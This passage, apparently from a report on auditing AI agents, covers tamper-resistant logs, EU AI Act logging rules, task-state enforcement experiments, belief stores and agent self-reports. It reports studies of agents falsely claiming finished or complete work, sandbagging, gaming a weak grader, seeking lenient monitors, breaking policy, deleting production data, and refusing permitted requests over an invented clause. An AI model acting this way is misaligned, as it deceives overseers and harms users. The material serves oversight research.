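A log like this might have helped in the staging case. If "verify" had scored below "call a tool" because of a very low gain score, the engineer could have inferred that the agent expected little benefit from checking the database, even though it never wrote that down. But the gain and uncertainty scores are the model's own estimates, and the controller only limits them to the range from 0 to 1. When Liu and colleagues tested the system on 200 questions that required combining several facts, the gain estimates correlated only weakly with the quality of the final answers (0.15), and the uncertainty estimates barely correlated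 at all (0.01).

The more inspectable controller also used more tokens, averaging 1,294 per question against 547 for an agent that chose its own steps. Its answers scored 0.236 for overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other agent's scored 0.266. So Liu and colleagues present the controller as a way to inspect and adjust an agent's token use, and don't claim that it makes answers more accurate.

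### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can run commands can often change any file its account has permission to write to. If the log is one of those files, it is no more trustworthy than the agent. An incident in July 2026 involved falsified log entries. An agent can also destroy a log by accident. A log stored on the volume that Cursor deleted at PocketOS would presumably have been lost along with the backups.

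To prevent this, a separate program should write the log. It should use an account whose password the agent never receives, and storage that allows new entries but not changes to old ones. The program should record each tool call before carrying it out, so that a call that crashes the system still leaves an entry.

A hash chain makes tampering easier to detect. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint, and finding a different text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The program gives each entry a fingerprint that depends on the previous one:

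- *h*(*n*) = *H*(*h*(*n*−1), *e*(*n*))

If somebody later changes the address in entry 3, the fingerprints of that entry and every entry after it will no longer match. A person or agent able to rewrite the entire journal could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the company needs to keep copies of recent ones somewhere else.

The chain protects entries only once the program has written them, and it can't add details the program never received. Suppose the staging agent had written a script that deleted accounts one by one. The surrounding software might have logged only the command "run cleanup script" and the result "success". To find the individual deletions, the engineer would have to check the database's own log, which would also serve as a receipt, meaning evidence from outside the model that the action took place.

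### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require operators of high-risk AI systems to keep logs. These systems include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration (Annex III) and AI built into certain regulated products (Annex I). An agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered, while one that tidies up a company's databases probably would not.

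*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, in the current text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance about what data to record for other high-risk systems.

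Articles 19 and 26 set out how long companies must keep the logs. Under the text in RGPD's *Article 19*, providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. The six-month minimum could matter in practice. Anthropic found its models' April break-ins in late July by going through stored runs, and a company that deleted its logs after a month would no longer have had the runs from April.

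None of these duties applies yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 8 July. The rules for high-risk systems, including all three articles, now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

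Delays in writing technical standards contributed to the postponement, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes two drafts relevant to Article 12. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June 2026. The European one, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment.

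Both drafts are about events. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* summarises the international draft as covering capabilities, requirements and an information model for "logging of events in AI systems". The contents list of the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has headings for identifying events, storing and protecting logs, and recording hazardous situations and possible modifications. It has no heading for a system's reasons, goals or beliefs. A company might log these to help it analyse a hazard, but neither Article 12 nor the draft's headings explicitly require them.

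*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that event logs will fall short even of what the law requires, because many serious failures happen between people and AI systems, for example when it is unclear who has delegated what or whether anyone is exercising oversight. It proposes a minimum record of those interactions. Entry 7 in our journal illustrates the problem. It shows that a standing approval allowed the deletion, but it doesn't show whether the manager had imagined an agent using that approval eight months later, or whether the engineer knew it existed. This is the paper's interpretation of Article 12, though, and a regulator might accept less.

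### A standard audit packet

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose recording more than events in *Transparency in Agentic AI*. Their Minimal Explanation Packet is a standard bundle of evidence for each agent decision. It contains a summary of the plan with rejected alternatives, references to the evidence the agent retrieved, the inputs and outputs of its tools, any safety rules it triggered, signatures with timestamps, and estimates of energy use.

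A program checks the packet before releasing the agent's decision. The signatures must be valid and the fingerprints must match the traces. The agent's plan must agree with its recorded actions to at least a chosen threshold *τ*, and any measured disparity between groups of people must not exceed a limit *ε*. If a check fails, the program flags the decision, alerts a person and rolls the action back.

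The staging agent would probably have passed, because its plan and actions agreed: it planned to delete unpaid accounts from "staging", and its calls went to a connection called "staging". Valid signatures and fingerprints would have shown that the packet was intact. The program would have caught the error only if somebody had added a check comparing the address with the database named in the request.

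Raza and colleagues list seven things that should be open to inspection: goals, beliefs, plans, memory, tool use, policies and outcomes. Their principle is that people should be able to observe anything that can influence an agent's later behaviour. The packet itself records less. Goals appear as a decision summary with "inferred intent", and beliefs appear as fingerprints of evidence and references to retrieved documents. The formal definition of the packet for a sample research agent omits two of the seven components, beliefs and memory. From a reference to the 1,240 rows, the engineer would learn what evidence the agent had received about the accounts, but not what it had concluded from them. Raza and colleagues have not tested the packet in a deployed system or with users, and leave that to future work.

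### What the journal settles

With a complete and protected journal, the engineer can establish that the agent sent three deletion requests to production after a single search, without looking up the address, and that the only approval came from a rule meant for staging. The engineer can then restore the accounts in the right order from a backup, correct the settings and rewrite the rule.

She can also rule out some explanations of the agent's behaviour. The address never entered its context, so the agent did not read it and ignore it. The logins entered its context at entry 5, and nine seconds later the agent asked for the first deletion. She cannot tell from the software's own records of those nine seconds whether the agent overlooked the logins or understood what they meant and carried on.

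## Does an agent act on the task state that has been written down?

A second line in the staging agent's task list, "check which database this is: to do", would have saved the accounts only if the agent had acted on it. A task list describes an agent's operating state only if it guides what the agent does, but an agent can have an accurate list in its context and still do something else.

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) measured how often this happens. They simulated purchasing projects in which a user asks an agent to carry out steps such as obtaining an insurance certificate or placing an order. The user asks for steps out of order, changes the plan midway and sometimes brings up finished work again. The researchers varied how the task state reached the agent while keeping the projects and the model the same.

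### The task-state machine

Zhang and colleagues' formal description of a project, the task-state machine, has four parts, *G* = (*V*, *E*, *σ*, *α*):

- *V* is the set of steps in the plan.
- *E* is the set of prerequisites. The pair (*u*, *v*) means that step *v* requires step *u*.
- *σ* gives each step a status: TODO, BLOCKED, DONE or CANCELLED.
- *α* is the set of finished steps that the user has explicitly authorised the agent to repeat for the current request.

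A program derives the status of each step, so nobody can set it by assertion. A step is CANCELLED if the user has cancelled it, DONE if it has a valid receipt, BLOCKED if a prerequisite is unfinished, and TODO otherwise. If the agent writes "I have sent the request to the vendors" but produces no receipt, the step stays TODO. The program can rebuild the state from recorded events, as with an event journal.

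A receipt looks like "ref RC-4808/#W1941". The first part is the step's completion code, which appears only in the plan and identifies the step. The second is the work-order number from the user's current request, which shows that the agent is recording new work rather than quoting an old receipt. In the main experiment the agent writes the receipt itself, so it is only a substitute for evidence from outside the model. In a smaller version with real tools, each tool wrote the work-order number to a file.

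An agent can go wrong in six ways:

| Error | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Re-execution | Repeats a finished step without authorisation |
| Superseded execution | Carries out a cancelled step |
| Premature execution | Carries out a blocked step |
| Omission | Fails to carry out a requested step that was ready |
| Unrequested execution | Carries out a step other than the one requested |
| Refused redo | Refuses to repeat a step when the user has authorised it |

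### Four ways to supply the state

Each project lasted 44 turns and contained the same tests: two requests for blocked steps, two new requests for finished steps, one question about a cancelled step and one genuine order to redo something. The instructions stated that each step is performed once. The agent worked under one of four conditions:

- **Raw transcript.** The agent had only the plan and the conversation so far.
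- **Exact checklist.** The test program added the correct status of every step to each user message.
- **Directives.** A separate call to the model worked out which step the user meant, and the software added one instruction about it, such as "step s10 is already DONE. Do not redo it".
- **Enforcement.** The agent received the same directives, and the software also refused any booking that conflicted with the task state.

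For directives and enforcement, the model extracted the steps and prerequisites from the plan, and the researchers did not correct its mistakes. The checklist came from the test program's own data and was always right.

Zhang and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the agent made no errors. The table gives the share of successful runs for Qwen3-235B, an open model, on ten-step projects, with 128 runs per condition. The middle column uses a more lenient score that ignores receipt codes the agent cites while explicitly refusing a request.

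| Condition | No reasoning before each turn, strict | No reasoning, lenient | With reasoning, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Exact checklist | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Directives | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Enforcement | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The strict score understates how well the agent handles a single request. With the raw transcript and no reasoning, the agent handled 91% of the scored turns correctly, but one mistake in a long project failed the run.

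The choice of score also affects how much the checklist seems to help. Under lenient scoring, the checklist accounts for most of the improvement, and the remaining gap between the checklist and directives is no longer statistically reliable on ten-step projects. The version with real tools helps to resolve this difference, because there the agent acts by calling a tool, and a stray code in a refusal has no effect. In 50 runs per condition, the success rate was 0.34 with the transcript, 0.62 with the checklist, 0.96 with directives and 0.98 with enforcement. An accurate checklist helped, but the agent still failed more than a third of the projects with it.

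### An agent that reads "DONE" and repeats the step

In one ten-step project, step s10 was to obtain the insurance certificate for the delivery. The agent did this at turn 15 and booked it under work order #W1941. At turn 20 the user mentioned the insurance again with a new work-order number, #W7375, but didn't ask the agent to redo the step. The agent should have confirmed that it had already obtained the certificate.

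With the raw transcript, the agent booked the step again. With the checklist, it noted that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" but still booked it again. With a directive, it replied that the work was complete under #W1941 and booked nothing. Under enforcement, it quoted the old receipt and also booked nothing, so the software had no booking to refuse.

To find out what the agent was relying on, Zhang and colleagues went back to 248 such moments from the raw-transcript runs. They kept the earlier conversation fixed, changed one thing and sampled eight new replies each time.

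| Change | Share of replies that repeated the finished step |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Add the exact checklist to the user's message | 0.10 |
| Add the checklist to the system prompt | 0.21 |
| Add the directive to the user's message | 0.01 |
| Rewrite the agent's earlier receipt as ordinary prose | 0.36 |
| Erase the agent's earlier reply | 0.79 |

Putting the checklist next to the request halved the number of repeats, but putting it in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) made no difference. Removing the agent's own earlier reply had a much larger effect. The agent seems to have judged what was finished mainly from the receipt it had written, so an operator who read only the checklist would have missed the record the agent relied on most.

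The replies suggest that the agent repeated the step because it treated the request as a new order. When the researchers reran the original requests with no randomness, the agent repeated the step 52 times, and in 42 of those replies it never mentioned that the step was already done. It checked the prerequisites, found them complete and went ahead.

A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, often failed differently. In 58 of the 103 cases where it repeated a finished step, it first stated that the step was done and that it would book nothing new, then wrote the booking line. With real tools it repeated finished steps only about 2% of the time, so the text format probably caused most of these failures. The failures also show that an agent can describe the task state correctly and contradict that description in the next line.

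### Ledgers that agents write themselves

In another condition, the agent kept its own ledger. It wrote entries giving a step's code and status, and the software showed them back to it every turn. Nobody checked these entries. Under strict scoring, the agent succeeded in 70% of ten-step projects, versus 55% with the accurate checklist. On a harder set of 15-step projects, the figures were 79% and 59%.

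Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a status commits the agent to it more strongly than reading one does. But under lenient scoring the ledger's lead shrinks to 0.81 against 0.79 on ten-step projects and 0.80 against 0.77 on the harder ones, so much of the advantage seems to come from how often the agent put receipt codes into its refusals. The ledger also did not reliably stop the agent from repeating steps. On ten-step projects, 24 of the 26 repeats the researchers checked occurred when the agent's own ledger already showed the step as DONE.

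Results from two memory systems fit the idea that agents give special weight to their own words. Both systems added retrieved information to the full transcript. One returned the agent's past exchanges word for word and raised success on ten-step projects from 0.38 to 0.67. The other, Mem0, returned paraphrases, and its success rate of 0.43 was not reliably different from that of the transcript alone. On 28 of the 66 turns where the agent with Mem0 repeated a step, the paraphrase had named that step as complete and given its receipt number. When software replaces a long context with a summary, the summary might record that a step is finished but omit the receipt that had kept the agent from repeating it, although the study did not test this.

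### What reasoning changes

On ten-step projects, letting the model reason before each turn raised success with the raw transcript from 0.38 to 0.80. With reasoning, moving from transcript to checklist, from checklist to directives, or from directives to enforcement made no statistically reliable difference, although success with enforcement, at 0.95, was still well above success with the transcript. On the harder 15-step projects, success was 0.63 with the transcript and 0.88 with the checklist. The reasoning and non-reasoning versions are separately released models, so they may also differ in other ways.

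Reasoning helped only when the agent knew the rule that each step is performed once. In an earlier set of runs, the instructions left out this rule, and the reasoning model succeeded with the transcript in only 29% of projects. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, completed all 32 projects from the transcript alone when it reasoned and had the rule, but only 16 of them when it reasoned without the rule. A newer agent may therefore need less help keeping track of its tasks, provided it has been told not to repeat completed steps.

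The reasoning model also made its own mistakes. Across ten sets of enforcement runs, half of them with reasoning, the agent declined 17 requests after the software had correctly instructed it to proceed. Twelve of these refusals came from the reasoning model, and in nine of those twelve it cited a "project terminated" clause that did not exist, even though the record was correct.

### Errors in an enforced record

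Enforcement works even if the agent ignores the record. Zhang and colleagues replaced the agent with a simple script that tried to book every request, and with the enforcement software in place, the script completed 99% of projects. The agent's score of 0.98 therefore shows that the software had the right task state, but it is almost no evidence of whether the agent did.

A wrong record can also do more damage when it controls the agent. The researchers corrupted the software's copy of the task state, for example by marking unfinished steps as DONE. An average of 0.84 corruptions per project reduced success from 0.98 to 0.72, and an average of 6.45 reduced it to 0.06. Most of the harm occurred when the agent obeyed a mistaken directive and skipped work it still had to do. At the lowest corruption rate, rebuilding the list of finished steps from the stored receipts would have corrected all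 43 affected decisions.

The model call that matches the user's request to a step can also cause errors. When the researchers had another model reword the requests, this call still chose correctly on 97.6% of the relevant turns, but success fell from 0.92 to 0.58 with directives and from 1.00 to 0.78 with enforcement. In a typical error, the call matched "the major equipment acquisition" to a neighbouring equipment step. The software would then report that the work was already done, and the agent would skip it. The rewording had no reliable effect on success with the checklist, because there the agent itself interpreted the request.

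Enforcement can also cause the agent's replies to mislead the user. In one set of runs with Qwen3.6-35B, the software refused 86 bookings but didn't tell the agent until the next turn. In 70 of those cases, the agent's reply to the user read as though the work had been completed. When the software instead reported the refusal before the agent replied, none of the replies about the 89 refused bookings gave that impression.

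The researchers also tried weaker and stronger controls on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The model had the airline's policy in every condition. Without these controls, Qwen3-235B made 26 booking changes that broke the rules. That fell to four when the software displayed the relevant facts and rules, and to zero when it enforced the rules. A warning that the agent could override by repeating its call left eight violations. In one of these, the agent acknowledged that a reservation did not qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it as a goodwill gesture because the simulated customer had mentioned a colleague's promise. Enforcement made no clear difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted such changes.

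### Why the order reverses on PM-Bench

On PM-Bench, a test of remembering to do things at the right moment, the displayed record worked best for Qwen3-235B. The agent goes through a simulated week in 80 short scenes and has to notice when each of 81 intentions falls due, which can depend on an event in the scene, the time, or information the agent has to look up. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the agent misses due tasks or selects ones that are not due.

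| How the state reached Qwen3-235B | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 0.67 |
| Ledger written by the agent | 0.71 |
| Displayed record | 0.77 |
| Directives | 0.71 |
| Enforcement of the model's judgement about what is due | 0.70 |
| Enforcement of task status only | 0.72 |

In the purchasing projects, the main difficulty was remembering what had already happened, which a receipt could show. PM-Bench removes completed tasks from the menu, so the agent cannot repeat them and there is little left for enforcement to prevent. The difficulty in PM-Bench is deciding whether a passage of text satisfies a condition. A model call made this decision for the directives. Only 72% of its announcements were correct, and the agent generally followed them. Of the agent's 20.8 wrong selections per run, the software had announced 17.5 as due. For Qwen3.6-35B, enforcing these judgements blocked about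 17 correct selections per run and reduced F1 to 0.55, below the 0.63 the model achieved with the transcript.

The agent's own ledger also lost its advantage. It had room for five items and missed changes that the separately maintained record captured. The separate record reminded the agent of the condition for acting on each intention, which cut its false alarms from 7.8 to 1.0 per run. But it did not make the agent look up hidden information, and the agent still missed all 15 intentions that depended on it. These scores are averages of four runs through the same simulated week, so the ranking might differ for another week.

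The staging agent had a similar problem. It could have looked up the address with one command, but it had no reason to do so unless something made it doubt where it was.

### The Belief-State Engine

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes a program outside the model that keeps track of that doubt by storing a probability for each situation the agent might be in. After every action, the program updates the probabilities and gives them to the language model, which chooses the next action. The model also receives fixed instructions, but not the history of actions and results.

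The update has two steps. The program first allows for any change that the action itself may have caused, then weighs each situation by how well it explains the new observation:

- Prediction: *p*(*s*′) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *b*(*s*), summed over every situation *s*
- Correction: *b*′(*s*′) = *Z*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) · *p*(*s*′) / *N*

Here *b*(*s*) is the old probability of situation *s*, *T* is the chance that action *a* turns *s* into *s*′, and *Z* is the chance of observing *o* in *s*′. Dividing by *N*, the sum of the *Z* · *p* values, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

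Suppose the engine for the staging agent starts with a probability of 0.95 for staging and 0.05 for production. The agent searches for accounts with no payment on record. A search does not change where the connection leads, so the prediction step leaves both numbers alone. The results then show plausible surnames and logins from that morning. Suppose an engineer has estimated that a search would return rows like these 2% of the time in staging and 90% of the time in production:

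- Staging: 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019
- Production: 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045
- Sum: *N* = 0.064
- New probability of staging: 0.019 / 0.064 ≈ 0.30
- New probability of production: 0.045 / 0.064 ≈ 0.70

The operator now has a dated entry, made before the first deletion, which gives a 70% chance that the database is production. But that figure depends on the engineer's estimates and on the situations she thought to include. If she had given production a starting probability of zero, because she assumed a connection called "staging" could not lead there, no number of customer logins would have raised it.

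Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the engine with the model gpt-4o on a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door gains 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses one point but indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the door more likely to be safe loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100). After listening twice with the same result, that door is 97% likely to be safe, and opening it gains about 6.7 points on average.

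The agent given the engine's probabilities usually listened again before choosing a door, and it succeeded in 38 of 40 runs (95%). An agent that saw only the latest reading and an agent that described its beliefs in its own words both always opened a door at once, and each succeeded in 32 runs (80%). This suggests that writing down a belief did not by itself make the agent more careful. But in a separate batch of 25 runs, the agent with the engine succeeded 84% of the time, so its advantage may be smaller than the first result suggests.

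On a larger task, finding weaknesses in six simulated computers, the three agents' scores were too close to separate. The paper's abstract reports better returns on both tasks, but the results support this only for the tiger puzzle. The researchers also planned more comparisons and a test on a second model but could not afford to run them.

### The Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System

The Belief-State Engine needs a complete list of possible situations in advance. Li and colleagues propose a more flexible store, the Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System, which can add new beliefs as messages arrive. They define a belief operationally, as a stored commitment that can influence action. The system keeps beliefs in a graph that links them to one another and to their evidence. A language model proposes each change, ordinary software checks where the evidence came from, and a final step accepts the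 change, reduces it, holds it for verification or rejects it.

For a change in the strength of a belief, the largest permitted change is:

- *B* = *η* · *Q* · (1 − *u*) · (1 − *r*)

*Q* is the quality of the evidence, *u* is the uncertainty about the belief, and *r* is the risk that the message persuades through pressure, such as urgency or repetition. All three run from 0 to 1, and the operator sets the scale *η*. The software also requires a minimum *Q* before it stores anything.

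In the staging case, the model might propose raising the belief "this connection leads to staging" by 0.95, citing the connection's name and the message "Connected to staging". Both come from the same settings file, so the software would count them as one source. If *Q* were 0.4, *u* were 0.5, *r* were 0 and *η* were 1, the largest permitted change would be 0.2. The operator would see a weak belief with one piece of evidence, which fairly reflects what anyone had established about the database.

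The system is mainly a proposal, but Li and colleagues have tested prototypes of parts of it. In 240 simulated attacks, each spread over four rounds of messages, an agent running on GPT-4o mini accepted 74 unsafe updates. A list of approved sources reduced this to 24. The full system accepted none and wrongly blocked none of 219 legitimate updates. In a simpler test with 400 attempts to make an agent choose a harmful tool, a list of trusted tools worked as well as the belief graph, and both stopped every attack. The paper also presents simulations, but these use rules of behaviour that the researchers assumed.

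These tests all concern what the system allows into the store or lets the agent do, and none compares the graph with what the language model itself takes to be true.

### When a belief store describes the model

The checklist at turn 20 would count as part of the agent's world model under Upreti and colleagues' definition, because the agent could have used it to choose its next action. The agent mentioned the checklist, but the checklist did not determine what the agent did. An external store describes the model only to the extent that the model's actions depend on it. An operator can test this dependence by changing one entry, rerunning the model and checking whether its actions change.

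The Belief-State Engine is designed to guarantee that an agent's choices depend on the recorded task state, by withholding the history. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that these choices depend on past events only through the stored probabilities, but they do not claim that the agent will choose well. The model still brings expectations from its training and might treat a 70% chance of production as a reason to check or as a reason to carry on. An agent that can see both the stored probabilities and its earlier conversation, as most current agents would, may rely on the conversation instead.

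With enforcement, the outcome can depend on the store even when the model's choices do not. Suppose the store records a 0.70 probability that a database is production, the agent still believes it is staging, and the software refuses the agent's request to delete it. The customers keep their accounts, but the store misstates what the agent believes. The runtime log might show this disagreement best, as a series of refused calls. In Zhang and colleagues' test with real tools, Qwen3.6-35B ran into refusals on 29 turns and tried again on 22 of them.

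## What is learned by asking the agent what it is doing?

An external store can misstate what an agent believes, so an operator may prefer to ask the agent directly. The agent can give this self-report before, during or after its work. Most measurements so far concern reports on finished work, and the results are not encouraging.

### Required reasons in tool calls

The software around an agent can block a tool call until the agent has explained it. In one design for coding agents, the command-line tool has three required fields: the command, a type chosen from a fixed list, and a reason.

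| Type | What the agent declares |
|---|---|
| collect-info | It is looking at something and changing nothing |
| change-state | It is making a lasting change that is part of the job |
| test-hypothesis | It is testing a belief; the reason must name the belief and what would refute it |
| verify | It is rerunning a known check on finished work |
| setup | It is installing or preparing something the work needs |
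| revert | It is undoing an earlier change that proved wrong |
| cleanup | It is removing temporary things that it created itself |

The same command can fall under different types. Running a test suite counts as "test-hypothesis" if the agent expects a particular failure, and as "verify" if the agent is confirming finished work. A runtime log shows the same line in both cases.

The staging agent's first deletion might have looked like this:

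- Command: delete 500 accounts with no payment on record, connection "staging"
- Type: cleanup
- Reason: "Remove leftover test accounts so that staging is ready for the next round of testing."

The agent didn't create these accounts, so the label "cleanup" doesn't fit, though it is a natural choice because the job is listed as "clean up staging". Software can detect this without understanding the task, by searching the earlier calls for one that created the accounts. It could just as easily reject a "collect-info" call that contains a delete command. The agent would then have to resubmit the deletion as "change-state", and the company could require a person to approve every call of that type.

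The mismatch shows that the agent's description doesn't fit its command, but it doesn't show why. The agent may have misread the vocabulary, assumed the accounts were left over from its own work, or picked a type that was less likely to need approval. The agent would also still write "staging" in the corrected call. A "test-hypothesis" call would have helped more, because the agent would have had to write something like "I believe this connection leads to the staging copy; a production address would refute it". But an agent with no doubts has no reason to choose that type, so the company would have to require such a test before every bulk deletion.

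Stated reasons sometimes expose a false belief early enough to correct it. In one trial of this design, an agent summarising a file of orders wrote that there should be four distinct customers, but the count its instructions called for was seven. A supervisor who read the reason could have caught the error before the final check failed. However, the trials cover very few tasks and do not measure how often a stated reason matches whatever produced the command. A model also writes its output in order, so a reason written after the command cannot have shaped the command's wording.

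An agent's correct statement about its situation may not affect what it does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid with walls, and separately asked it about the same positions. In three of the failures described, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked, yet chose to move that way. The answer and the move came from separate runs, so the model may not have worked out that the way was blocked when it chose the move.

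### Do agents report their own misconduct?

An experiment from August 2026 tested whether reasoning models would report their own misbehaviour during a task. The models had one tool for reporting it to a monitor and another for switching that monitor off. They had instructions to report any misbehaviour in their reasoning, but nobody questioned them about a particular step.

Each task contained a temptation. Some were maths or science problems with a planted hint, which in one version looked like leaked material. Others were requests for advice that came with stored facts about the user, such as age, that might bias the recommendation. A separate model, GPT-5, read each complete session and judged whether a report was warranted.

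| Instruction about the tools | Reports as a share of warranted cases |
|---|---|
| Use is optional, with no reward or penalty | About 16% |
| The model must use at least one tool | About 87% |
| The model's evaluation depends partly on using one | About 147% |

These figures compare the number of reports with the number of warranted cases, so one of them can exceed 100%. They don't show that the reports concerned the right cases. Pressure mostly produced reports of minor misbehaviour. Reports of medium-severity misbehaviour stayed close to zero, and no model reported any of high severity.

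Models strongly preferred reporting to an AI monitor over a human one. When the human monitors had three different ranks, models favoured the AI and the junior human and almost never chose the most senior. The researchers conclude that models seek out the most lenient monitor. The models' stated reasons were efficiency and the burden on staff, which the researchers dismiss as confabulation because the tool descriptions mention neither. This argument is weak because a model could have learned from its training data that senior staff have less time.

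### Claims of finished work

Many operators read little more than the agent's final report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) checked such reports against the agents' tool calls. The researchers gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review. All the files in a job fitted into the model's context window. The researchers counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to it had reached the model.

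By that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The table shows what they then told the user, for four of the models and for all twelve combined.

| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap | Incomplete runs: did not mention it | Incomplete runs: claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
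| GPT-5.6-sol | 41.0% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.0% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| All twelve | 32.1% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

The false claims hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 76.8%, but their users knew that someone still had to check the files. The researchers chose large, scattered sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates don't apply to every job.

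Agents also often make false or unsupported claims when they report on ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents and found at least one such claim in 37.24% of them. They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved.

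Many of these claims accompanied real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. Another reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older version of the program. The staging agent likewise reported "done" after carrying out every step on the wrong database. Users took an average of 4.3 further turns to sort out a disputed claim. The recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes, with a median of 5.6.

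An agent's admission of failure seems more trustworthy than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, all nine unsupported reports claimed completion, and the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but the pattern is plausible because an agent has little to gain from inventing a failure.

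Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways that training could produce false claims. Graders may reward a convincing summary because they can't tell whether the work it describes was done. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, so they never learned the difference between finishing a task and saying they had finished it. They did not test either explanation. Under both, a model could make false claims without intending to deceive.

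### Training a model to confess

If training rewards the appearance of success, a developer can try rewarding honesty separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The training worked in four steps:

1. The model answers a request, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, style, safety and other qualities.
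2. A system message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions the answer should have satisfied, says whether it satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone.
4. That score affects only the confession. The model keeps whatever reward its answer earned, even if it admits to cheating.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) explains why honest confessions should earn more reward than lies. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward. If the model could also fool the confession grader half the time, lying to it would be rewarded half the time. But a model that cheated can say exactly how it did so, which the grader can easily check. Honesty earns more as long as the grader accepts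 an honest confession more than half the time.

OpenAI's researchers tested the argument with a weak grader for both parts. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words. Its confessions became more accurate during the same training, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures.

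The headline result from OpenAI's tests is a 4.4% probability of a "false negative", meaning that the model broke an instruction and did not confess. This probability is measured over all cases, not just those in which the model broke an instruction, so a model that broke its instructions in 4.4% of cases and never confessed would get the same score.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news summary of the research, gives a fuller breakdown for five tests of hallucination, which is the invention of facts:

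| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| **Hallucinated** | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| **Did not hallucinate** | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model failed to admit about 7% of its hallucinations (2.9 out of 42.1), and about 22% of its confessions were false. The published figures don't account for 4.7% of cases. The model admitted at least half of its violations in eleven of the twelve tests and fewer than half in the other.

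The case for expecting honest confessions depends on the grader being able to check them. An admission of cheating comes with evidence, but a claim to have done nothing wrong can be as hard to check as the original work. A capable model might also learn to confess to something trivial and omit the rest. When Barak and colleagues examined a later, improved version of the training, confessions had got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay below a score that would have prevented its deployment.

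OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to genuine confusion, which is reassuring about the model's honesty. But a confession would not help our engineer, because the staging agent would list the instruction "delete the test accounts from staging" and mark it as satisfied.

### Wrong reports without any intent to mislead

When an agent is asked why it did something, as when the engineer asks about the deletion the next morning, it can compose a sensible reason from the text in its context. Another model given the same text could do so equally well. The reason may be true, but it doesn't show that the agent consulted whatever led to the deletion.

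People can also be wrong about why they made a choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the classic experiments in Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper, in which participants sincerely and confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

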